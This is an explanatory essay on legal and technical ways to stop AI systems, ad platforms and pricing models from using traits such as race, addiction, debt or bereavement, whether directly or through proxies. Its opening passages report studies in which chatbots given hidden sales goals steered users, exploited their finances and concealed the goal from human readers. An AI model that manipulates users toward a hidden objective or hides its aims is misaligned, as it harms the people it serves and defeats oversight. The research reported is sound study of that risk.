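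Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden goal in at most about 2 percent of replies. GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the goal, but pushed it less when users had money trouble. In one reply, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

That reply is a good argument against an input ban for chatbots. An assistant that could not consider the airline customer's finances would have less reason to steer her to the larger refund. The harm comes from using that information against her, which a use ban can forbid. The difference between models also suggests that developers can train assistants to respect such a ban, though Jiang and colleagues don't know what OpenAI did to get this result.

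Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, not what customers did, but they cite evidence that people follow this kind of advice. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained software to separate replies that exploited a customer's situation from other sales talk, and it was 83 percent accurate. But when the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, two people who read 50 replies could tell whether a business had set a goal only 56 and 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

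None of these experiments quite shows a chatbot discovering a weakness that the user hasn't revealed. The airline customer said that money was tight, and the therapy users came with descriptions that hinted at their character. The movie study did use unstated traits, but these were race, sex and age. It seems possible for a current model to infer from someone's messages that he gambles compulsively and then use this to sell him something, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from combining separate findings.

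### How much does personal data add to persuasion?

A ban on using traits protects people from persuasion only if knowing the traits makes persuasion work better. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that it does. The researchers had 900 people debate a social or political question with another person or with GPT-4. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

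That figure combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating GPT-4. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article called that difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported in September that they had made a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3 to +128 percent, so the experiment was too small to show whether the data helped.

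A much larger experiment found a small benefit from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Giving a model information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method of personalizing added more than one point, whereas telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the 8.3 it achieved when told only to be persuasive.

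The two experiments' results are compatible, because the first one's interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. But the second had about 85 times as many people, so it gives a far better estimate for political opinions.

How well personalized messages persuade may depend on the kind of data used. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic one.

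Trials from 2026 also had mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals tailored to their age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring raised donations or other responses in one of two experiments. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse. Participants had only a 10-cent bonus to give away.

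In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people read experts' advice about a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The most persuasive version was neutral in tone and did not tailor its explanations. The tailored versions announced that they were drawing on the person's job or hobby, which may have put people off. A system that tailors its arguments without saying so might be more persuasive.

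Chatbots also need an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. Forty percent of the people with the stealth chatbot never got a message about basic income.

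This experiment did not test the added effect of personal data. Its results are reassuring about politics, which few people discuss with a chatbot unprompted, but less so about shopping. Someone who asks an airline's assistant about a refund has already raised the subject the airline wants to persuade her about.

Personal data may have more effect on what people reveal. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from September, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had the results of a long personal questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot over the five days, but personalization did not make them feel closer to it or regret sharing more.

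The number of personal details people shared rose faster with the chatbot that had memory. The difference was small, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the many outcomes tested. If the difference holds up, memory could lead people to share more, which would give the chatbot more to use in later sessions. People were also less willing at first to take a personalized chatbot's advice. This was true even in the group whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the wording of the chatbot's instructions probably explains part of the reluctance.

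The trials give little support to the fear that knowing someone's age, sex or politics makes a chatbot much more persuasive. If such data add half a point, forbidding them does little to hinder a campaign or protect voters. But none of these trials measured what a chatbot gains by knowing that someone is in debt, addicted or grieving. Those traits change how people respond to an offer, so the small effects found for demographics may not apply to them. Discrimination and privacy are also reasons to forbid the use of race or religion, whether or not the persuasion works.

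### What Meta and OpenAI leave out of ads

What people tell a chatbot can also affect the ads they see. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose posts and ads on its apps, starting that December. It said it would not show people ads based on conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership.

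This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories of data and has the same gaps. If a woman tells the assistant that she is behind on her rent, or that she has been lonely since her husband died, the list doesn't clearly stop Meta from using this to choose her ads.

When OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to test ads in ChatGPT, it said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, or in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are. It also said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Keeping ads out of a conversation about depression protects the user during that conversation, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the conversation can affect an ad she sees the next day in a chat about travel.

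Both companies' rules work by topic, but people can reveal a trait without discussing it. In separate conversations, a woman might ask a chatbot where to buy a wig, which recipes are easy to swallow, and where to park near a hospital. Each question could pass as shopping, cooking or travel, but together they suggest she is being treated for cancer. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would probably let all three through.

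## How can a system be built so that the trait has no influence?

Engineers can keep a trait out of a system's decisions in several ways. The simple methods remove inputs. The more thorough ones change how the software learns, and they need data on the trait itself.

Deleting the trait from the inputs is the weakest method. It requires no data about who has the trait, but in the gambling example it left 80 percent of the compulsive gamblers on the mailing list.

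### Deleting the features that correlate with it

An engineer can also delete the features that are likely to stand in for the trait. She takes a sample of people whose trait she knows, measures how strongly each feature correlates with the trait, drops every feature whose correlation exceeds some threshold, and retrains the model.

It is hard to decide which correlates of a forbidden trait to exclude along with it. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use to predict outcomes such as reoffending and missed court dates. All eight exclude race, and six also exclude education, employment or both. None excludes criminal history, which probably correlates with race as well. Yang and Dobbie could find no principle behind these choices. In their own data from New York City's courts, every feature they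 considered correlated with race, so excluding all correlates would have left nothing to predict with.

Deleting a proxy can also produce a new one. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) trained a model on about 48,000 US census records, without marital status, to predict who had a high income. The model relied on relationship status, which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status. When they deleted that field and retrained the model, it contained a different proxy, built from age, sex and capital losses. Deleting those features too might have made the model much less accurate.

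### Admitting only approved features

A stricter rule allows only approved features. Prince and Schwarcz include this among their remedies for proxy discrimination, and the New York and California laws on minors' feeds work roughly this way. The method doesn't require trait data, but someone has to decide which features to approve. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) suggests admitting a feature to a credit model only if it has a causal link to creditworthiness. Bank balances and rent payments pass that test, but hair length and taste in music don't, even if they predict default.

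The test is less useful for a gambling app, because the hour at which people play may well affect how they respond to a bonus. Approved features that are harmless individually can also reveal the trait when combined, like the three betting habits in the earlier example. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law journal article, proposes that lawmakers cap how much proxy power a variable may have and adjust the caps as courts and developers learn more. A cap on single variables would miss such combinations, so it would have to apply to the whole set of variables.

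### Averaging out

Averaging out keeps the correlated features but stops them from standing in for the trait. The engineer first trains the model with the trait included. To score someone, she runs the model once for each value the trait could take, leaving that person's other features as they are. She then averages the results, using the same weights for everybody:

h(x) = Σ m(x, d) × P(d), summed over every value d of the trait

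Here x stands for the person's other features, m(x, d) is the model's prediction for someone with those features and trait d, and P(d) is the share of the population with trait d. The formula does not use the trait of the person being scored.

In the gambling example, m is 50 percent for a compulsive gambler and 10 percent for anyone else, whatever the hour. Everyone therefore scores

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

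which is below the 20 percent cutoff, so the app messages nobody.

A model trained without the trait in effect computes a similar average, but with weights that depend on the person. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this as an implicit inference of the trait. The numbers from the gambling app show the difference:

| User | Weight on "compulsive", trait deleted | Score | Weight on "compulsive", averaged out | Score |
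|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays after midnight | 47% | 28.8% | 10% | 14% |
| Does not | 2.4% | 11.0% | 10% | 14% |

Pope and Sydnor developed the method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) for models used to set prices or decide eligibility. They illustrated it with data from an American program used to predict which unemployed people will need help finding work. In 2022, Mathias Lindholm and colleagues gave it the general form above and called the result a discrimination-free insurance price.

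### Where averaging out fails

The method removes a trait's influence only to the extent that the training data record the trait. Suppose the app has correct labels for half of its compulsive gamblers and treats the other half as ordinary users. Of the 130 late players in the "ordinary" group, 40 are unlabeled compulsive gamblers, so the group's late players now deposit 22 percent of the time. After averaging, late players score 23.7 percent, and the app messages all 170 of them again. This is a serious problem for addiction, grief and debt, which companies seldom record well.

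Averaging out can also remove the trait's influence completely and still leave the group more likely to be targeted. Suppose playing late makes everyone 15 percentage points more likely to respond to a bonus, whether or not they gamble compulsively. Late players then score 29 percent and the rest 14 percent, so the app messages the same 170 people as before, 80 of whom gamble compulsively. The trait has no influence on any score, but compulsive gamblers are still much more likely to get a message because a larger share of them play late. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows the same tension in insurance by constructing a price that involves no proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most popular tests of equal treatment between groups. An insurer can reasonably reply that the remaining difference reflects risk, but a betting company can't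 use that defense if the bonus harms the people who receive it.

A subtler failure occurs when a feature matters only for people with the trait. Suppose compulsive gamblers deposit 60 percent of the time if they play late and 10 percent if they don't, while everyone else deposits 10 percent of the time at any hour. Averaging out the trait gives a predicted deposit rate of 15 percent for players who play late and 10 percent for those who don't. An app that messages only players above 20 percent would message nobody, but one that always messages its 170 best prospects would choose late players because of a pattern that exists only among compulsive gamblers.

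Different weights solve this problem. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) note in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* that the weights can be any socially justified set. If the app puts all the weight on "not compulsive", everyone in the last example scores 10 percent and the hour has no effect. Lam does something similar for credit, training the model with race and then scoring every applicant as if they were white. For a vulnerability trait, scoring everyone as if they did not have it seems better than using the population average, since the average still includes some of the profit from exploiting people who have it.

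Neither version works if a feature value occurs in only one group. Lam's example is a degree from a historically Black college. Very few white people have one, so the model can't separate the effect of the degree from the effect of race. Lam would remove or replace that value and keep the rest of the education data.

### Collecting a trait in order to ignore it

To use averaging out, a company needs to know the trait for the people in its training data, but not for new customers. A ban on collecting the trait or training with it therefore rules out the method, but a ban that applies only to live decisions does not.

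The law on using a trait to remove its influence varies by trait. The European Commission's guidelines on unisex insurance let companies use sex in calculations for their customers as a whole, as long as individual prices don't differ by sex. Data on health and ethnic origin are harder to use because the GDPR prohibits processing them without explicit consent or another exception. The EU's AI Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict safeguards. A betting company could hardly rely on that exception to use addiction data, since keeping addicts off a mailing list is not obviously a correction of bias. In the United States, a lender that trained a model with race to neutralize its influence would be taking a legal risk under Regulation B.

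Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the privacy problem by keeping the trait away from the company. In their design, an insurer sends customers' other features and their claims to a trusted third party, which holds a deliberately inaccurate record of the trait. The third party trains the model and returns the prices.

A small calculation shows why inaccurate records can be enough. Suppose 10 percent of customers gamble compulsively, and the record is right for a random 80 percent of people and wrong for the other 20 percent. It will then mark 26 percent of customers as compulsive, and only 31 percent of those marked really are. But anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true share:

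(26% − 20%) / (80% − 20%) = 10%

Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to the whole pricing model, and they cover the case where the error rate is unknown. Their third party also returns a separate prediction for each value of the trait. For a gambling app, returning only the average of these predictions would be safer, because the marketing team has no legitimate use for an estimate of how each customer would respond if he were an addict.

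### Race in New York's bail decisions

Yang and Dobbie tested averaging out on the records of 264,379 male defendants whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013. They used models to predict who would miss a court date, then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. When the model used race directly, 63.6 percent of those released were Black. Deleting race raised this share to 69.5 percent, and averaging it out raised it to 70.4 percent. Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race out instead of deleting it would have meant releasing about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period.

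Their second proposal is to train the model only on white defendants and then apply it to everyone. They suggest this because police may arrest Black people more readily, which would make a criminal record weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one. When the simulation released half of defendants, the result was similar, at 70.3 percent. When it released 70 percent, this method released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than deleting race did.

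Both methods use race when building the model, which raises a constitutional difficulty. Under the Equal Protection Clause, American courts apply strict scrutiny to government decisions that classify people by race, requiring a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. Yang and Dobbie answer that the clause forbids treating people differently because of race, and their models give the same score to a Black and a white defendant with the same record. They add that courts have not treated the census's recording of race as a suspect classification.

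Prince and Schwarcz, by contrast, argue that averaging out "explicitly discriminates" while building the model in order to prevent discrimination in the result. Yang and Dobbie's proposals also date from 2020, three years before the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Averaging out seems easier to defend than training only on white defendants, which requires a government agency to discard people's records because of their race. The Equal Protection Clause binds only governments, so statutes govern private feeds and shops instead.

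### Cutting a proxy out of the program

Datta and colleagues look for proxies inside a finished model. They say a program uses a proxy for a trait if some part of its calculation is closely associated with the trait and also influences the output. Their examples come from the Target case. A retailer might send baby ads to people who buy prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion, and also to enough customers who never look at ads that pregnant shoppers are no more likely than others to be sent one. A test of who receives the ads would not detect the proxy, even though the program still checks for vitamins and lotion.

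Association runs from 0 to 1:

association = 1 − [H(part | trait) + H(trait | part)] / H(part, trait)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula tests how well the part predicts the trait and how well the trait predicts the part. Checking only the first direction would rule out nearly every model that uses purchases, because a full purchase history can predict pregnancy even though the history can't be predicted from pregnancy. Influence is the chance that the output changes when one person's value for the part is replaced with that of another person chosen at random.

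For the gambling app that tests only whether someone plays after midnight, the test's association with compulsive gambling is 0.17 and its influence is 0.28. Both exceed 0.1, the threshold Datta and colleagues set for each measure in their census example, so the test would count as a proxy by that standard.

Their detection program checks every part of a model against the two thresholds. A person then judges whether each proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted which students would get poor grades, the program flagged "studies little" as a proxy for drinking, and the researchers accepted it because study time is plainly relevant to grades. If a proxy is unacceptable, a repair program tries replacing nearby parts of the calculation with constants and keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. In the gambling app, the midnight test would be replaced with the same answer for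 everyone.

The method requires access to the model's code and data on who has the trait. It can miss a proxy made up of many weak parts. Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so one program may meet it while another that always gives the same answers does not. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, extends the approach to linear regression. The neural networks that run large feeds have far too many parts for the original search.

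### Erasing the trait inside a neural network

A neural network turns each user's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. Engineers can try to remove information about the trait from those numbers.

In *adversarial training*, they train two models against each other. The first builds the representation and predicts deposits from it. The second, the adversary, tries to guess from the same numbers who gambles compulsively. The first model learns to minimize

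error in predicting deposits − λ × adversary's error in guessing the trait

where a larger λ sacrifices more accuracy to hide the trait. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tried this in 2018 on tweets, with race, gender and age as the traits to hide. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. But when they trained a new classifier on the finished representations, it recovered the traits well above chance. The first model had learned to beat one opponent without removing the information.

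LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the smallest change to the representation that makes its average the same for people with and without the trait, so it does not have to beat an opponent. After that change, no linear model can predict the trait from the representation any better than by guessing its overall rate, though a nonlinear one still might. Suppose one internal number is +1 for half of compulsive gamblers, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged, but any later layer that squares it can separate the groups perfectly. The researchers who removed race and gender signals from small chatbots also found that erasing one trait could disturb another.

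Complete erasure would go further than averaging out. An app whose representation contained nothing about compulsive gambling would have to message the same share of compulsive gamblers as of other users. If it still sent 170 messages, about 17 would go to compulsive gamblers instead of 80. The app would also lose any legitimate information that differed between the groups, which is a good reason not to use complete erasure for a medical model.

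### What does it cost?

Deleting a trait often reduces accuracy only slightly. In the New York bail data, the model explained 4.5 percent of the variation in missed court dates with race and 4.3 percent without it. Yang and Dobbie also cite a tool for predicting violence among psychiatric patients, whose developers found that leaving out race made only a trivial difference. These results don't show that the trait's influence is gone, since accuracy may hold up either because the trait never mattered or because other features have taken its place.

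Methods that deal with the proxies should reduce a system's performance more when the proxies matter more. Datta and colleagues inserted artificial proxies for alcohol use into a model that predicted students' grades, then repaired it. The share of predictions that stayed the same fell in proportion to the proxy's influence. Pope and Sydnor report that averaging out preserves more accuracy than banning the disputed variables outright. Imana and colleagues found in 2025 that the system Meta built to even out the delivery of housing ads raised advertisers' cost per person reached. They also designed an alternative that cost less.

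None of these figures concerns addiction or debt, where the loss could be much larger. In the gambling example, the app gets 50 deposits from its messages when it uses the trait, 49 after deleting it and none after averaging it out. The company loses all the revenue from the mailing because the model relied only on the compulsion. A large loss is some evidence that the system was making its money from the trait.

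### Which methods survive retraining?

Feeds and ad systems retrain constantly on recent user behavior, so a fix that works on the current model may not work on a later one.

| Method | Trait data needed | Work at each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the trait | None | None, but the model can learn new proxies |
| Deleting correlated features | A sample | Test all features again, alone and together |
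| Approved features only | None, unless reviewers test for proxies | None while the list stays the same, but the model can combine features in new ways |
| Averaging out | Everyone in the training data | Train again with current trait data |
| Cutting out proxies | A sample | Search and repair the new model |
| Adversarial training | The training data | Repeat it, then test with a new classifier |
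| LEACE | A sample | Recalculate the change for the new representation |

An approved list is the easiest to maintain, because an engineer can enforce it with a check that blocks any unlisted feature. Averaging out also holds up well, as long as the company keeps collecting the trait. If it reuses labels from two years ago, the system counts people who have since become addicted as ordinary users, and their habits become proxies for addiction again. If the method succeeds and the gambling app messages nobody, the company stops learning how people respond to a bonus, so its estimates slowly go out of date.

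Old records can also restore a deleted trait. When the app still used the trait, it messaged all 100 compulsive gamblers and nobody else. If the company deletes the trait but keeps a log of who received last year's bonus, the log is an exact copy of the deleted field, and the next model can train on it.

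## How should a ban be worded?

A ban on every use of a trait would forbid averaging out the trait's influence, and it would stop a betting app from using signs of addiction to avoid targeting addicted users. A drafter therefore has to decide how to describe what is banned, which data the ban covers, what a company must know to violate it, and when the company may still use the trait.

### Traits, standards or permitted inputs

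Credit law uses a closed list of traits, so companies know in advance what they may not use. Participants at a CCIA roundtable in September 2026 discussed how hard it would be to replace "clear-cut categories" of vulnerable people with a definition that depends on someone's circumstances at a given moment. But CIPL (2026), another industry group, objects even to rules based on age or health status, because they would overlap with existing EU law.

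A closed list of forbidden traits misses any that its drafters did not think of, but lawmakers can let an agency add to it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would do this for "dark patterns" (interface tricks such as fake notifications). It would ban ten of them outright and let the European Commission add more without a new law. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover the proposal's whole blacklist of unfair practices. A list of traits could work the same way. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects questions about how far the Commission may go, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The choice of which traits to forbid seems closer to an essential element than the choice of which interface tricks to ban.

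An open standard forbids a kind of conduct without naming traits. Under a proposal from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, a trader who exploits "digital asymmetry and/or digital vulnerability" would breach professional diligence. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for a ban on any personalization that exploits vulnerabilities, and mentions profiles with labels such as "fragile senior". Wording like this could cover grief, debt and a low phone battery.

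The drawback of a ban that says only "do not exploit" is that someone has to prove exploitation in each case. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that dark patterns kept spreading even though consumer law often prohibited them already, and she welcomes the new blacklist for that reason. Engineers also need a more specific rule when they decide which data a model may read.

A list of permitted inputs, as in the laws on minors' feeds, excludes even data that nobody thought to ban. Gillis warns that in lending this could shut out people without a formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities. She cites a lender whose model used nontraditional data and, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at average rates 16 percent lower. A teenager whose feed ignores her late-night scrolling loses much less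 than someone denied a mortgage, so permitted lists suit feeds better than credit. For ads and prices, a list of forbidden traits backed by a general standard seems the best compromise.

### Inferences, groups and ZIP codes

A ban that covered only recorded data would not have applied to Target's pregnancy score, because Target inferred the score. New Jersey's pricing law therefore includes inferred data, and Maryland's covers data that identify a protected trait "by implication". Solove objects that almost any data imply something sensitive. A drafter can answer much of this objection by forbidding particular uses of an inference rather than possession of the data. The wording should also cover mistaken inferences. If a woman buys a pram for her sister and a company then charges her more because it takes her for a new parent, she deserves the same protection as an actual new parent.

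The wording also determines whether a ban covers groups or only individuals. One of Maryland's price rules forbids using personal data to set a higher food price "for a single consumer". A store might try to avoid this rule by sorting shoppers into segments of 500 and charging more to the segment that seems short of money. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut's and New Jersey's definitions both include prices set for groups of consumers, which would cover that segment. These definitions would also cover student discounts, so both laws need exceptions for them.

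A ban can also name a proxy for a protected trait. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has treated two employer practices as civil rights violations. According to LegiScan's *IL HB3773*, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected classes, and may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for those classes. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2025) lists the decisions covered, from recruitment and promotion to discipline and dismissal. Illinois was one of the first states to ban this proxy expressly, according to Law and the Workplace's *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI* (2024).

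Naming ZIP codes makes the rule easy to understand and should deter managers from using them to avoid Black applicants. But the words "as a proxy" are open to dispute. An employer could say that it uses ZIP codes only to estimate commuting time, or that its software came to rely on them without anyone intending it. It could also switch to street addresses or distance from the office. The effect ban in the same law is a useful backstop in all these cases.

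A model bill by Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo, which Gillis discusses, would instead stop credit scores from giving significant weight to "data points or combinations of data points that are highly correlated" with traits such as race, sex or age. Unlike a ban on ZIP codes, this wording covers combinations. But the drafter still has to set a limit on correlation, and a strict limit could rule out income as an input.

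### What must the company know?

The DSA and the proposed Digital Fairness Act protect minors from profiled ads only if the company is reasonably sure that they are under 18. The Brussels think tank CERRE had recommended this test in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). The test spares companies from liability for facts they could not know and from having to investigate their customers. But it also rewards companies for not learning which customers are minors.

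A "should have known" test covers a company that ignores an obvious pattern in its own data. The industry replies that a company worried about failing the test will collect more sensitive data to be safe, a problem called the vulnerability paradox.

Both tests usually concern what a company knows about one customer. For a ban on using a trait, what the company knows about its system matters more. A betting company may not know that a particular man is an addict, but it could survey a few hundred volunteers and discover that nearly half its bonuses go to addicts. A law requiring it to know that much would make it test its model on a sample, but not keep a file on every customer. This avoids much of the paradox, though some people would still have to disclose their addictions for the test.

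### Should consent lift the ban?

Maryland lets stores offer special prices to customers who agree to share personal data. The DSA's ban on ads based on special category data has no exception for consent. The argument for allowing one is that adults can judge what suits them. A man with diabetes, for example, may want ads for sugar-free food.

Consent works badly when the trait itself weakens the person's judgment. After the Court of Appeal's ruling in *RTM*, a gambling addict in Britain can validly consent to betting ads by ticking a box. Companies can also wear people down. Domínguez de Olazábal recalls that they made cookie consent hard to navigate, and that people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law.

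A drafter could instead let the system use a forbidden trait to fulfil a user's request. If the man asks a shop's assistant for sugar-free biscuits, it may use the fact that he has diabetes to find them. His request doesn't give the shop general permission to use his health in its marketing.

### Exceptions and evasion

A workable ban needs exceptions for protecting customers, for research and for testing systems for bias, but each can become a loophole. A company could call any marketing experiment "research", and a team that holds a list of addicts in order to protect them could pass it to the sales department. New Jersey's limit on reusing discount data without the customer's consent is a useful model for preventing this. For a list of addicts, the drafter should forbid reuse even with consent.

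Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act adds a general rule against circumvention. According to Sibony and colleagues, it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness, which contains the rules on personalized ads and prices. Any breach of that chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so a regulator would not have to show that the conduct distorted anyone's behavior.

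Such a rule could apply to a trader that is barred from computing an addiction score and buys a "late-night engagement score" from a data broker instead. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a company that avoids finding out who is vulnerable. The proposal doesn't require companies to look, so not looking is probably lawful, but it might not be lawful for a company to stay uncertain by deleting a warning sign it already had.

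### Should the rule test results instead?

Gillis thinks lawmakers who regulate inputs make a basic mistake, which she calls the input fallacy. One of her examples is the Apple Card. In 2019 a man complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Even if that was true, sex could still have influenced the limits.

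She proposes a test in three stages. The lender first settles on its data and its algorithm. A regulator then runs the finished pricing rule on hypothetical borrowers, which it can do before any real customer gets a loan. Finally, the regulator examines the prices, and can check whether similar borrowers of different races pay the same and whether the gap between races is larger or smaller than under a baseline such as the lender's old method.

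The main objection to such a test is that it needs a benchmark for fair treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender charges white borrowers an average of 6 percent and Black borrowers 6.8 percent. The gap is 0.5 percentage points among people with the same income and debts, and 0.1 among those who also have the same credit score. The lender looks nearly blameless if the credit score is a fair basis for comparison, but Gillis notes that common scores leave out rent payments, which puts minority borrowers at a disadvantage. If the lender's previous method produced an overall gap of 1 point, its current method is an improvement, though the gap is still 0.8. Gillis accepts that the criteria are disputed and deliberately doesn't set an exact test.

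Equal results can also be the wrong benchmark for a vulnerability trait. An app that sends bonuses to 17 percent of compulsive gamblers and 17 percent of everyone else meets that benchmark, but the bonuses are still likely to harm the compulsive gamblers who receive them.

These are good reasons to write the benchmark into the rule, but not to give up on testing results. Meta's settlement set a figure for the skew in housing ads, and Colorado compares insurance premiums with expected costs. Input rules have a different weakness, because companies can use them as a legal defense. In 2019 the US housing department proposed that a company could defeat a disparate-impact claim by showing that its algorithm did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected traits. The department dropped the idea from its final rule in 2020. A lender could have met that condition and still charged minority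 borrowers more. A better statute would forbid using the trait, so that engineers know what to build, and would include a separate rule on results that a company could still break while obeying the first.

### A model clause and four tests

A first attempt at the rule on use might read:

> A company may not use a customer's race, health, age, addiction, bereavement or financial distress, whether recorded or inferred, to choose the offers, prices or replies the customer receives.

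The six traits are examples, and the wording should work for other lists.

A furniture shop deletes race from its pricing model, but the model still charges $60 more for a sofa in a mostly Black postcode. The first draft of the ban allows this, because the shop has neither recorded nor inferred anyone's race. If its analysts retrain the model with race included and the postcode's effect falls to $20, the cost of a longer delivery, then the other $40 came from the postcode standing in for race. A ban on postcodes would forbid the whole $60, and a ban on deliberate proxies might forbid none of it. The clause should forbid the part of the charge that disappears once the model takes race into account, which here is $40.

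The first draft forbids detecting a customer's addiction in order to stop offering them bonuses, since withholding a bonus is a choice about offers. The clause needs an exception for protection, but "for the customer's benefit" would be too loose, because a sales team can say that about anything. Naming the permitted acts, such as reducing sales pressure and giving warnings, is safer. The exception can't extend to race, or a platform could hide housing ads from Black users and call it reduced sales pressure. Discrimination law would have to prevent the same abuse with age or disability.

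Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a eulogy for her father, and it offers her a $300 memorial album. The first draft of the clause rightly forbids the offer, but it also forbids a more tactful reply, because the assistant would be choosing that reply based on her bereavement. The clause should therefore cover selling, pricing and prolonging use, but not replies in general. If she asks where to order funeral flowers, the assistant should be free to help.

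A cinema's app advertises tickets at $8 for people over 65 and $12 for everyone else. The first draft forbids this discount because it uses age to set a price. Connecticut and New Jersey allow published discounts on uniform terms for broad groups, and the clause can do the same. If customers have to claim the discount themselves, the cinema has no reason to guess anyone's age.

With these corrections, the clause becomes:

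> A company may not use a customer's race, health, age, addiction, bereavement or financial distress to choose what to promote to the customer, what price to charge or how to prolong the customer's use of a service. This ban covers traits the company has inferred, rightly or wrongly. It also covers other data, alone or combined, to the extent that their effect on the choice would disappear if the system took the trait into account. The company is responsible for effects that reasonable testing would reveal. It may use these traits, except race, to reduce sales pressure, give a warning or offer free help; to answer a customer's request in the customer's interest; or to give a published discount that anyone in a broad group can claim. It may use any of these traits, including race, to study, test for or remove their influence. It may not use data held for these permitted purposes for any other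 purpose. It may not arrange its data, software or contracts to avoid this clause.

The revised clause would stop the gambling app from using late-night play as a stand-in for compulsion. It would still let the app use late-night play if playing late made every user more likely to accept a bonus. Compulsive gamblers play late more often, so they would get more of the messages, and only a rule on results could cover that case.

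### What wording cannot settle

Some of the remaining disputes are about fairness, and more precise wording would only clarify which side the ban takes. For example, part of a postcode's effect may reflect local incomes, and the clause lets a shop use that part. Someone who thinks segregation caused the low incomes may reasonably object, as Hellman's historical definition of a proxy would suggest.

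People also disagree about how far to protect customers from their own wishes. RTM wanted the betting ads, at least at the time, and the grieving woman might have treasured the album. If a ban uses the words "in the customer's interest", a judge has to decide such cases without knowing whose view of that interest counts. Even the cinema discount makes a 25-year-old on a low wage pay $4 more than a wealthy pensioner. Most legislatures accept that result because they think older people deserve the help, but a definition of age discrimination can't prove them right.

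## How can an auditor tell whether a forbidden trait is being used?

A betting app can delete its addiction field and still use late-night play in its place, so an auditor has to test how the app behaves rather than rely on its list of inputs. Some tests need the company's code and data, but several well-known audits needed no cooperation.

### Paired accounts

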